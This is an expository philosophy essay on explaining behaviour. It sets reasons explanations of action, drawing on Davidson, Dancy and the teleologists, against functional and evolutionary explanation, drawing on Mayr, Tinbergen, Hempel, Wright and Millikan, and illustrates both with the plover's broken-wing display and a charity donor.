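# Reasons and functions in the explanation of behaviour: the intentional stance, functional explanation and self-ascribed intentions

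## What it means to ask why an agent did something

Some explanations of behaviour cite the agent's purpose, as when we say that a woman crosses the road because she wants to post a letter. Others cite an effect of the behaviour and a history in which that effect helped to establish it. For example, people blink because blinking keeps the eye clean. Philosophers and biologists have long argued over how these two kinds of explanation are related and which creatures each fits. The plover, a small shorebird, is a useful case because both seem to fit it.

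Plovers nest on open ground. When a fox or a walker comes near the nest, a parent may leave the eggs, move into plain view and flutter slowly away, dragging a wing as if it were broken. Stanford University's *Distraction Displays*, a short 1988 essay by Paul Ehrlich, David Dobkin and Darryl Wheye, adds that some birds also call or flash brightly contrasting feathers. An intruder that follows the bird moves away from the eggs, and the bird then flies off unhurt. Ornithologists call this the broken-wing display. Why does the bird do it?

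One answer describes what happens in the bird. It sees the intruder and becomes alarmed, and its nerves and muscles make the wing spread and trail. Alarm seems to be essential, since the Stanford University essay reports that nobody can induce a tame bird to display.

Another answer is about how this particular plover came to have the display. "They do it instinctively," the ornithologist Léna de Framond says in Audubon's *Injury or Illusion*, adding that they do not learn it. Experience still affects when they do it, and birds that people repeatedly approach without harming may display less or stop. A third answer is about the plover's ancestors. *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution* (de Framond, Brumm and colleagues, 2022) reports the display in 52 families of birds and suggests that it evolved several times. A fourth answer is about what the display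 achieves. Predators that follow the parent miss the eggs, so parents that display well should leave more young.

Perhaps the plover drags its wing because it wants the fox away from its eggs. Unlike the other answers, this one may have nothing to describe. The bird certainly has the muscles and ancestors those answers refer to, but whether it has a want of this sort is an open question.

### Mayr's two kinds of cause and Tinbergen's four questions

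Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, thought that biologists had wasted much effort arguing over answers that did not conflict. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes, which he considered equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, the warbler has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to the season. The days had grown short enough to make its body ready for migration. And on that day, a cold air mass arrived with northerly winds.

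The short days, the cold air and the bodily state they acted on set this bird flying on this night, and Mayr called them the *proximate* causes. He called the lack of winter food and the bird's inherited constitution *ultimate* causes, meaning causes with a history, which natural selection had built into the species over thousands of generations. The word "ultimate" was unfortunate because it suggests a real cause behind an apparent one, which Mayr did not mean. According to Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, he later recommended "evolutionary" instead.

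Mayr's example of a needless quarrel is about why tadpoles grow legs. Earlier writers had explained the growth as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland can make its legs grow at any time, even when it is far too young to live on land. Loeb's finding explains what starts the growth, but not why frogs have a system that normally starts it shortly before they leave the water.

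Two years after Mayr's paper, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the field more finely in "On aims and methods of Ethology" (ethology is the biological study of behaviour). He took three problems that he credited to Julian Huxley (causation, survival value and evolution) and added a fourth, ontogeny, which is the development of the individual. Biologists now teach them as Tinbergen's four questions. Nesse sorts them under Mayr's two headings. Applied to the plover, the four questions are as follows.

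| Tinbergen's name | A common later name | What it asks about the display | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Mechanism | What, in the bird and around it, sets the wing trailing? | Proximate |
| Ontogeny | Development | How did this plover come to have the display? | Proximate |
| Evolution | Phylogeny | In which lineages did the display arise, and out of what? | Ultimate |
| Survival value | Adaptive significance | How does displaying affect the number of young that survive? | Ultimate |

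Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, argues that treating Tinbergen's four questions as separate levels is a logical error. Survival value helps drive evolution, so it can hardly be an alternative to it, and understanding how a behaviour develops requires asking both what causes the development and what good it does. As Taborsky points out, Tinbergen himself called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical". Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes is also hard to apply in some cases. He counted the warbler's genetic constitution as an ultimate cause, but the genes act within the bird during its life, so Taborsky counts the interplay of genes and environment as proximate.

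Others complain that Mayr separated the two kinds of cause too strictly. Laland, Sterelny, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, trace both good and bad consequences to the influence of his account. The criticism leaves intact the modest claim that the questions differ, so that an answer to one does not automatically compete with an answer to another. *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes*, which objects to the strict separation, still accepts this claim as "valid and non-contentious". *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) goes a little further and holds that many apparent disagreements disappear once the parties see that they are answering different questions about the same trait.

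### Where the agent's own purpose belongs

Mayr's two kinds of cause and Tinbergen's four questions don't include a separate category for what the bird wants, and they don't need one. If the plover wants the fox away from its eggs, that want is a current state of the bird and, together with what the bird sees, causes it to lower its wing. *Four principles of bio-musicology* (Fitch, 2015) counts as proximate all the factors that help to explain why a particular organism does something, and a want that moves the bird is plainly one of them. The agent's own purpose, if it has one, therefore belongs under causation.

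Explaining a plover's behaviour by what it wants doesn't compete with explaining it by nerves and muscles, any more than it competes with explaining it by natural selection. If a plover can want something, its wanting presumably consists in something its brain does, so "it wants the fox to leave" and "these cells are firing" may describe the same process at different levels of detail.

People often treat the bird's purpose as if it were the evolutionary answer, mostly because both mention a result, and often the same one. The US Geological Survey captions one of its photographs *Adult Piping Plover showing broken-wing display to lure predator away from nest*. The caption is true if the bird is trying to lure the predator away. It is equally true if no plover has ever tried to do anything and the display evolved because parents that trailed a wing lost fewer eggs. The word "to" covers both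 meanings, so a reader cannot tell which one the writer had in mind, and quite possibly the writer had not distinguished them.

Philosophers have also been suspicious of purposes in general because explanations that cite them mention a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists complaints that Mayr collected about teleological explanations, which appeal to ends or goals. Among them are that such explanations let the future cause the past and that they assume a mind where there is none. The first complaint fails for both readings of the caption. A want comes before the behaviour it causes, even if the thing wanted has yet to happen. In the evolutionary case, the effects that explain the behaviour are those of earlier displays by birds now dead. The complaint about minds is more serious, but it applies only to someone who reads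 the caption as a statement about the bird's wants without evidence that it has them.

The result an animal wants can also differ from the result that explains why its behaviour evolved. A warbler that hatched in June has never experienced a winter, so it can hardly be flying south in order to avoid starving in one. A plover can want a fox gone without thinking about how many descendants it will leave. A bird might also have desires that produce a distraction display without wanting to lead the predator away. According to the Stanford University essay, some students of behaviour have held that these displays come from the parent's conflicting desires to attack the predator, return to the nest and flee.

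Mayr wrote that an individual can act purposefully but a historical process such as natural selection cannot. If an organism is well adapted, that is not due to any purpose of its ancestors or of Nature. This seems right, and it means that the purely evolutionary reading of the caption involves no one's purpose. But Mayr ascribed purposeful action to anything that runs a program suited to its circumstances, including a computer. He called this a purely mechanistic purposiveness, and a plover could have it without wanting anything.

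### Some words

Much of the trouble comes from words that everyone uses and few people define.

*Behaviour* is anything an organism or a machine does, including sneezing and shivering. An *action* is behaviour that the organism or machine produces for some purpose of its own. A footballer's fall is an action if he dives to win a penalty but only behaviour if a defender's boot knocks him over, though the two falls may look exactly alike on film. An *agent* is something that can act in this sense. Biologists and engineers often use the word more loosely, for anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them. A plover is an agent in the loose sense, but whether it is one in the stricter sense depends on whether it has purposes.

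A *purpose* is a result that someone aims at, or that something is for. A carpenter's purpose in picking up a hammer may be to hang a picture, while the hammer's purpose is to drive nails, even though the hammer doesn't aim at anything. This distinction is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato thought the ends that living things serve come from outside them, from a divine craftsman who built the world on a model, whereas Aristotle placed the end within the living thing itself. In 1943, Norbert Wiener and colleagues proposed a deflationary view, on which attributing goal-directed behaviour to an animal or a machine means no more than "purpose controlled by feed-back". A thermostat's behaviour is goal-directed in this sense because it detects the gap between the actual temperature and the set one and acts to close it. This notion works well for engineering, but it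 doesn't settle whether the thermostat wants anything, and most people would say that it does not.

An *intention* is an agent's resolve to do something, or the aim with which it is acting now. *Intentionality* is philosophers' term for the property of being about something. A belief that the fox is near is about the fox, and so is a fear of the fox, though a frightened person may have no intention at all. The distinction matters for the plover, which could easily have inner states about the intruder (where it is, how fast it is coming) without intending to mislead it.

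Finally, the word *function* has three meanings in these debates: one from evolutionary biology, one from the analysis of complex systems and one from the philosophy of mind. Each needs its own definition where an argument depends on it. Even careful writers can use the word confusingly. Mayr called the study of proximate mechanisms "functional biology", and Nesse objects that this has confused people ever since, because the study of what traits are good for belongs to evolutionary biology.

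### When two answers compete

Two answers to "why did it do that?" can both be true when they answer different questions. We therefore need to know when they compete and when someone has mistaken one for the other.

*Distraction, Displacement and Alarm* (Radford, 1986) describes a sighting that shows both possibilities. Radford was watching a lapwing, a relative of the plovers, sitting on its eggs in a rough pasture. When a man with a terrier on a lead came within about 200 metres, the bird ran out and trailed a wing in front of them. Later a grazing sheep approached. The lapwing stayed on its eggs until the sheep was two metres away, then ran out and trailed a wing again. The sheep took no notice and walked closer to the nest. The bird then, "as though sensing failure", flew up and dived at the sheep, screaming, until with its mate's help it had driven the sheep off.

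Perhaps the lapwing wanted the sheep to go away, saw that the display was not working and tried something else. Or perhaps any large animal that comes close enough sets off an attack, whether or not the display has worked. These two accounts compete, since both are explanations of what made the bird dive. Radford's sighting cannot show which is right, because the sheep ignored the display and came closer at the same time. The claim that natural selection favoured lapwings that behave like this competes with neither account, since it would be true on either.

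The theory of conflicting desires is harder to classify. The Stanford University essay sets it against the view that the display evolved directly as a defence against predators. Whether the two conflict depends on what question each is meant to answer. They are rivals if both are theories of how the display first arose, but both can be right if the first describes what goes on in a bird today and the second explains why birds with such conflicts did well.

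What the bird's display does and how it evolved don't settle what the bird is trying to do. One common mistake is to infer that the bird must be trying to protect the eggs because the display protects them. Another is to infer that the bird cannot be trying to do anything because the display is an instinct produced by natural selection, even though some wants, such as hunger, are innate.

The evolutionary answer does, however, affect how we should weigh the evidence about what the bird wants. Suppose all we know is that the display usually leads predators away from the nest. We would expect this if the bird wanted to lead them away, and almost as strongly if it were following a fixed routine shaped by selection, because selection would have kept the routines that worked. Since the display's success is about equally likely on both hypotheses, it is weak evidence that the plover has a purpose,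 even though it is what makes the plover look so purposeful. Better evidence would have to come from unusual situations, in which a bird that wants the intruder gone and a bird with a fixed routine would behave differently.

Asking people why they did something seems to be a short cut, but they may be lying or sincerely mistaken. When the footballer tells us whether he dived, he is making a claim about a proximate cause, that is, about what moved him at that moment.

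## Explaining an action by the agent's reasons

If the footballer admits that he fell in order to win a penalty, he gives a *reasons explanation*, which explains an action by the considerations, beliefs and desires for which the agent did it. He seems to be naming a cause of the fall, but many philosophers in the mid-twentieth century denied that reasons cause anything, and some still do. The issue is difficult partly because "reason" has several meanings.

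### Othello's reasons

In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has convinced him, falsely, that she is unfaithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses this example to distinguish three kinds of reason.

A *normative reason* is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action. Othello had none for killing Desdemona, since she was faithful, and even infidelity would hardly have favoured killing her. A *motivating reason* is the consideration in whose light the agent acted, whether or not it was true or good. Othello's was that Desdemona had been unfaithful. An *explanatory reason* is any fact that explains why the agent acted, including facts that the agent did not consider. That Othello believed Iago's story and that he was jealous are both explanatory reasons. But as the original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia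 of Philosophy entry points out, he did not act in the light of his jealousy. He was thinking about what he believed Desdemona had done, not about his own state of mind.

One consideration can be a reason of all three kinds. Suppose a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity. That consideration favours the tax, it is what she acts on, and it explains what she does. But if she introduces the tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, she acts for a different reason, even though the tax will still reduce obesity and she may know that it will. An agent can therefore have a good reason to do something and do it for a different reason.

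### Davidson's argument

Donald Davidson based his argument that reasons are causes on this gap. He made the argument in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers of the time thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to change their minds.

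Davidson's first premise is that someone who does something for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. He calls the attitude a *pro attitude*. The term covers desires, moral views, social conventions and passing fancies. It doesn't imply approval, since a man could have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. The belief and the pro attitude together are the *primary reason* for the action. In conversation we usually mention only one of them, because the other is obvious.

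A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is at home. These are all descriptions of one action. His wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but it isn't his reason for alerting the prowler. Similarly, Othello had a reason for killing Desdemona but not for killing a faithful wife, which he never meant to do.

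The second premise is that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make the trip sensible, but suppose he goes only for the haircut. In Davidson's own example, a poisoner wants to spare Charles pain and also wants him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led to the poisoning.

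Larry's desire for a haircut and his desire for a soda both make sense of his trip, but only the haircut was his reason for going. Davidson's third premise is that causation best explains this difference. Larry's desire for a haircut, together with his belief about Gus, caused him to go, while his desire for a soda did not. Davidson concludes that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

Davidson acknowledges that this argument rests on the lack of a better account, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to supply one. Philosophers call this demand Davidson's challenge. In *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, Fritts presents it as requiring a rival theory to show how reasons bear on the action a person actually performs, as well as on the one she should perform.

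Davidson considered at length a rival view held by the philosopher A. I. Melden, who had described a driver raising his arm to signal a turn. Melden thought that the reason explains the movement by letting us see it as part of a familiar practice. Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action. But a driver might approach a turn, know that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raise his arm to wave to a friend. We can know from the setting that he had a reason to raise his arm without knowing whether he raised it for that reason.

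There is no law that people who want haircuts go to the barber, but Davidson argued that the want can still be the cause of the action, since we often know what caused an event without knowing any law that would have predicted it. Someone who sees a rock break a window can be certain that the rock broke it, even if nobody can say in general which blows will break which windows. Davidson thought that some law must cover the cause and its effect, but that it may describe them in different terms, perhaps those of physics. (Whether the want itself causes anything if physical states do all the causing is a question for functionalism.) So saying that Larry went because he wanted a haircut does not predict that anyone else who wants one will go.

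### The logical tie between reasons and actions

Melden also argued that reasons are the wrong sort of thing to be causes. He held that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. But a driver doesn't count as intentionally signalling a turn unless he wants or intends to signal one. So the want and the action are not logically distinct, and the want cannot cause the action.

Davidson replies that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between the events described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, yet the sun's rays and the burn are different things. Similarly, if we describe a fire as "what the spark caused", it follows trivially that the spark caused it, but the spark is still a cause of the fire. We can also usually describe the action without mentioning the want. For example,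 "he wanted to turn on the light" and "he flipped the switch" are logically independent.

On a subtler version of the worry, wanting to do something simply means being disposed to do it. "He did it because he wanted to" would then resemble "it dissolved because it was soluble", which is true but tells us little. Davidson answers that a want has other signs too, including feelings and different kinds of action. For example, Larry might frown at the mirror because he wants a haircut. These replies defeat Melden's argument, but they show only that reasons *can* be causes.

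### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself raised a harder problem for the causal theory in his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act". In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen and the rope slips. He has a primary reason for letting go, and it causes his hands to open, but he never chooses to let go and does not do so intentionally.

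Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right mental states cause the right movement in the wrong way. Davidson thought it doesn't help to add a step in which wanting to be rid of the weight causes the climber to want to loosen the hold, because the second want might unnerve the climber just as the first did. He despaired of spelling out what "the right way" is.

A different example, which he took from Daniel Bennett, may be easier to handle. A gunman shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally, and things went wrong only after that. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser propose that a result of this sort is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the agent planned, and the gunman's plan did not include the pigs.

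The climber's causal chain goes wrong inside him, so appealing to his plan does not solve the problem. Mele has suggested that an intention must be the immediate cause of the movement, with no attack of nerves in between. Others require the movement to be sensitive to the agent's information. A man who drops his companion on purpose will open his hands wider if the rope sticks, and will try something else if he notices that a latch still holds the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands make no such adjustments. Harry Frankfurt concluded that we should look less at what precedes an action and more at whether the agent guides it as it happens. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) goes further and recommends replacing causal theories of action with an account based on control.

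That seems an overreaction. The climber example shows that a belief and a desire can cause the movement they make reasonable without the agent acting for that reason, but it doesn't show that an agent can act for a reason that played no part in causing the action, which is the possibility Davidson's conclusion rules out. Larry's haircut and his soda still differ in some way, and guidance alone doesn't explain the difference, because Larry guides his steps to the barber equally well whichever of them explains his going.

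### Are reasons facts or states of mind?

Davidson's primary reasons are states of mind, but people seldom treat their own states of mind as reasons for acting. In an exception described by John Hyman, a man is convinced that the security services are pursuing him and goes to see his doctor *because* he is convinced of it. His reason is that he has this belief. If his reason were that he was being pursued, he would be more likely to go into hiding.

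Jonathan Dancy argues that motivating reasons are not mental states. It must be possible, he says, to act for a good reason, so a motivating reason must be the kind of thing that could favour an action. The fact that it is raining, for example, favours taking an umbrella. If motivating reasons were mental states, nobody could act for the reason that it was raining, and so nobody could act for the reason that favoured the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now agree that motivating reasons are not mental states.

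The view that reasons are facts has difficulty with agents who act on false beliefs, as Othello did. Dancy and others answer that Othello acted for a reason that was false. Peter Unger thinks this makes no sense, because it is inconsistent to say that someone's reason was that the store was going to close, but that it wasn't going to close. Those who agree say that Othello acted on something that only appeared to him to be a reason. In 2000 Dancy also held that a falsehood can explain an action, so that "he took his umbrella because it was raining" could be true on a dry day. Few found this credible, and by 2014 he had given it up. He now says that what explains the action is that the agent did it *for the reason that* it was raining, which can be true even if it wasn't raining.

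The dispute is largely about which kind of reason one means. Othello acted on Desdemona's supposed infidelity, as Dancy says, but she was not unfaithful, so her infidelity can't have caused the killing. If Davidson is right, the cause was Othello's belief that she was unfaithful, together with his desire to defend his honour. Davidson's primary reason is thus an explanatory reason, and its content supplies the motivating reason. *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* notes that Dancy also rejects Davidson's argument that action explanations are causal. The claim that motivating reasons are facts does not require him to reject it.

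### Goals without causes

Scott Sehon and George Wilson respond directly to Davidson's challenge. They hold that a reasons explanation is teleological, and that stating an agent's goal is not implicitly a causal claim. They therefore need a non-causal way to distinguish the reason an agent acted on from a reason she merely had.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation* sets out three things Sehon would have us consider when we explain behaviour by the agent's goal. The behaviour should be an appropriate way to achieve the goal, given what the agent believes. The goal should be of value to her. And certain counterfactuals should hold: if the goal had called for different behaviour, she would, other things being equal, have done that instead. Sehon and Guido Löhrer give the example of Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would still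 have eaten it had it been tasteless, but not had it been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health.

Carl Ginet answers by appealing to an intention that accompanies the action. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru gives the example of Amelie, who has two friends in Chicago and goes there to see only one of them, Carol. On Ginet's view, Carol is Amelie's reason for going because Amelie intends to meet her by making the journey. The intention need not cause the journey.

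A follower of Davidson will ask what makes these statements about goals true. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* suggests that Davidson would have thought "in order to" itself needs a causal analysis. Capraru, though a causalist, concedes that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have met the original challenge, but poses a new one, which is to explain why people so often do what they have reason to do. This is no surprise if reasons cause actions, but it looks like an enormous coincidence if they don't.

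Wilson says that it is simply a fundamental fact about agency that someone with no objective in view will not even try to act. But how rational people are seems to depend on ordinary causes. Capraru imagines that after a bad night he eats a whole meringue pie he had meant to share with his dinner guests, and that he eats sensibly the next day because he has slept. A fundamental fact should not depend on how well someone slept. Sehon apparently accepts some of this difficulty. According to Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon regards the success of everyday psychology in explaining behaviour as a mystery.

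Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, calls the dispute a stalemate because causalists cannot say what deviance is and teleologists have difficulty handling counterfactual situations. Capraru's challenge seems to favour the causalists. But both sides expect a true reasons explanation to have consequences for what the agent would have done in other circumstances, so we can test one without first settling what reasons are.

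### A donor with an audience

A woman at a charity dinner gives £50 to a flood appeal while her colleagues watch. The flood victims need the money, and the gift entitles her to some tax relief. She knows all this. Did she give in order to look generous, to help the victims, or to reduce her tax?

We can ask what she would have done if one of these attractions had been missing and she had known it. A change she did not know about would give her no reason to act differently. The need is hard to remove on its own, since her colleagues admire the gift partly because of it. So suppose she privately learns that the appeal already has all the money it can use, while her colleagues still think it is short of money. If she had only one reason for giving, we can make the following predictions.

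| Her only reason | If nobody could see the gift | If she knew the money was not needed | If there were no tax relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| To look generous | She keeps her money | She gives | She gives |
| To help the victims | She gives | She keeps it, or gives where it is needed | She gives |
| To reduce her tax | She gives | She gives | She keeps her money |

The last row describes an odd person, because tax relief normally returns only part of a gift, and someone who cared only about money would do better to keep the £50. The relief is more likely to have worked together with another reason. Perhaps she wanted to help but could afford £50 only because some of it would come back to her. In that case she would have given less, or nothing, if either the need or the relief had been missing. Or perhaps the need and the audience were each enough on their own, so that only taking away both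 would have stopped her. Asking only about the audience would not distinguish this donor from one who never cared about her colleagues' opinion.

The test can also mislead when the agent has a second reason that would have moved her without the first. Capraru quotes a case from Fritts, in which a woman goes to buy eggs because she is attracted to the stallholder, though she also needs eggs for omelettes. If the stallholder were away, it seems, she would go for the omelettes, and the test would wrongly rule out the attraction as her reason. Fritts replies that the omelettes are not moving her, so something further would have to change before they did. Capraru's own example is harder to answer. He goes to the supermarket because avocados are on discount, without thinking of the yogurt he is running out of. With no discount to distract him, he might well have remembered the yogurt and gone anyway.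 The donor may be like this. She thinks only of how she looks while her colleagues are watching, but alone with the appeal leaflet she would have noticed the flood and given just as much.

Suppose she would have kept her money if nobody had been watching. The audience then helps to explain the gift, but it would be the opposite error to conclude that she gave in order to impress anyone. Being watched may have made her nervous, and nerves may have made her reach for her purse, much as nerves loosened the climber's grip. Or the sight of a colleague may have reminded her of a promise to give. In that case the promise was her motivating reason, and the colleague's presence was only an explanatory one, like Othello's jealousy.

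We can learn more by changing what would serve each goal, as Sehon's condition suggests. If she wants to look generous, she should welcome a chance to give the same sum more visibly, and lose interest if her colleagues think that giving is showing off. If she wants to help the victims, she should switch to another charity on learning that this one wastes its money, whether or not anyone would notice. A donor who was merely nervous would have no particular tendency to respond in either of these ways.

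So anyone who says that she gave because the victims needed help implies that she believed they needed it, that she saw this as a point in favour of giving, and that it made a difference to what she did. Normally, this last condition means that she would not have given if she had known the need was gone, unless another reason would have led her to give anyway. The explanation does not imply that her belief was true, that this was her only reason, that she reasoned before giving, or that other people with the same belief will give.

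The donor takes on the same commitments when she explains her own gift. She can usually state her reasons without consulting evidence, and Elizabeth Anscombe made this kind of self-knowledge central to her account of intention. But if the donor says she gave to help the victims, but would have left the leaflet on the table if the room had been empty, she may be as mistaken as Davidson's poisoner.

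## Explaining a behaviour by its effects

A wish to look generous can explain why a woman gives £50 to an appeal, because she has the wish before she gives. A *functional explanation* explains why a behaviour or trait exists or persists by citing one of its effects rather than a prior wish, as when a biologist says that vertebrates have hearts because hearts pump blood. But a heart must exist before it can pump, so it is hard to see how the pumping could explain why the heart is there.

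Justin Garson, in *The Strangeness of Functions*, illustrates the puzzle with zebras. Some biologists think zebras' stripes cool them, others that the stripes help draw them into herds, and Tim Caro thinks they deter biting flies. Newspapers reported Caro's work as the discovery of why zebras have stripes. Taken at face value, this means that zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies. But stripes can deter flies only once a zebra has them, so the explanation seems to make a later effect the cause of an earlier one. Philosophers call this the problem of *backwards causation*.

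Explaining why something is there by its effects is easy when someone foresaw those effects. Suppose someone swallows bacteria because the bacteria make the gut more acidic, which helps digestion. The bacteria are in the gut because of what they do there, but only because the person believed beforehand that they would do it. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) gives the example of a sundial, whose upright is there because its shadow tells the time. This explanation is true because whoever put the upright there expected it to cast a useful shadow. Now suppose that the upright is a fragment of a ruined building that fell onto a mosaic, and that the local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time is now its function, but that isn't why it is there.

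A functional explanation of an artefact is therefore a short form of an explanation by reasons, and the reasons belong to whoever made the thing or put it in place. Vertebrate hearts and zebra stripes have no such maker, unless God made them. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that God exists on the ground that biological functions require a designer. Anyone who wants to explain hearts by their function without a designer needs some other link between the heart and its effect.

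### Hempel's objection

In 1959 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued that citing a thing's function does not explain why the thing is present. According to McLaughlin (2009), in *Basic Positions in Philosophy of Science*, Hempel and his contemporary Ernest Nagel both started from the practice of physiologists and anthropologists, who study part of a body or society by asking what role it plays in the whole. Hempel held that an explanation should let us deduce the thing it explains, or at least give us good grounds for expecting it. Applied to the heart, the argument that Cummins takes from Hempel runs as follows.

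1. This animal is functioning adequately in its normal conditions.
2. It can do so only if its blood circulates.
3. If it had a heart, its blood would circulate.
4. Therefore, it has a heart.

The conclusion does not follow, because something other than a heart might circulate the blood. It would follow if we changed the third step to "its blood would circulate only if it had a heart", but that step is false, since surgeons can keep blood flowing with an artificial pump. Philosophers call an alternative that would do the same job a *functional equivalent*.

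Nagel accepted the repaired version and defended it with a different example. He pointed out that, as far as anyone knows, green plants cannot photosynthesise without chlorophyll. Cummins replies that this defence fails for organs such as the kidneys. The function of your left kidney is to remove waste from your blood, but a healthy right kidney could do this alone. If a thing's function had to be something the body could not do without that thing, a healthy person's left kidney would have no function.

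The plover's display has functional equivalents too. A bird that nests on open ground has to keep predators from its eggs, but it could do this by attacking the predators, or by sitting still and relying on camouflage. Nobody could therefore have deduced the trailing wing from the danger to the eggs. Hempel thought that functional analyses seem to explain a trait at least partly because we already know that it is there.

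The objection that something else could have had the same effect is weaker than it looks. As Davidson pointed out, we can know what caused something even if we could not have predicted it, so the history of plovers might explain why they trail their wings even if a slightly different history would have given them another defence. Cummins agrees that the existence of alternatives is not a serious problem in itself. He thinks that inferring the heart's presence from its effects would fail to explain the heart even if the argument were valid and its premises true. We can work out the height of a building from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that height. To explain why a thing is there, we have to cite a cause of its being there.

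### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973) put the missing cause into the definition. On Wright's analysis, the function of X is Z if:

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with decisively changing the direction of the debate. He thinks much of the work of the next twenty years refined Wright's idea, though several of the people who did that work denied it.

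The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both are consequences of its being there, but only pumping explains why it is there, so only pumping is its function. Noses hold up glasses, but that isn't why people have noses. Wright's formula covers artefacts as well as organs because it leaves open how a thing's effect came to explain its presence. Someone may have chosen the thing for its effect, or natural selection may have favoured it.

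Cummins thought that, in any ordinary sense of "because", the heart is no more there because it pumps than because it thumps. If "because" has a special sense in which the pumping does explain why the heart is there, he complained, Wright had not said what that sense is.

Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that Wright's formula also counts too many things as functions. In his example, a scientist builds a laser with a rubber hose that carries chlorine gas. He notices a leak in the hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak releases gas, and it is still there because it does, as he would otherwise have mended the hose. So by the formula, the leak has the function of releasing gas, which is absurd.

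The example depends on an ambiguity in "is there", which can refer to how a thing arose or to why it has lasted. The leak has lasted because of the gas but did not arise because of it. Requiring that a thing first arise because of its effect would not solve the problem. The first organ that ever pumped blood cannot have arisen because it pumped blood, so the requirement would exclude hearts as well as the leak.

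### Selection among ancestors

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid both difficulties by building a history of selection into the definition of function. A trait's *selected-effect function* is the effect for which past selection favoured it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited the genes for such hearts. Today's hearts therefore exist partly because earlier hearts pumped. As with the plover's display, the effects that explain the trait are in the past.

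Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, calls functions of this kind *proper functions*. Roughly, a thing has F as a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, they did F partly because of the features it copied from them, and it exists because they did F. A thing can also derive a proper function from whatever produced it. For example, an antibody can have the function of fighting a new virus that none of the animal's ancestors encountered, because the immune system does its own job by producing such antibodies.

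The leak in Boorse's hose is not a copy of earlier leaks that released gas, so it has no proper function. The heart's thumping also has no proper function if it made no difference to how many offspring our ancestors left. Cummins mentions two writers who pointed out that heart sounds help people survive because doctors use them in diagnosis, but the stethoscope was invented much too late for this benefit to explain why people have hearts.

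A claim about a selected-effect function is about the past, so evidence about the past can refute it. This is why Caro collected historical records of where tsetse flies lived. If there had been no biting flies where zebras evolved, his hypothesis would be false, however well stripes repel flies today. Similarly, a film of foxes following displaying plovers would show that the display works now, but not that this effect is why it evolved.

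Defining functions by history also explains how something can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it diseased. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru cites an example from Millikan's earlier work: the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, even though most never do.

One objection is that natural selection can't be part of what "function" means, because William Harvey correctly identified the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan answers that she is not analysing what people have in mind when they use the word. She compares her definition to the statement that water is H2O, which is true although people talked about water for centuries without knowing it. Neander does want to analyse a concept but, according to the Stanford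 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only the one that the relevant scientists use.

A stranger objection concerns an exact double of you that forms by accident when scattered molecules come together in the right arrangement. Its heart would beat just like yours, but Millikan accepts that it would have no proper function, because it is not a copy of anything. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. This seems right if we want to know why the double has a heart, since it has one by accident, but the double's history hardly matters if we want to know how it stays alive.

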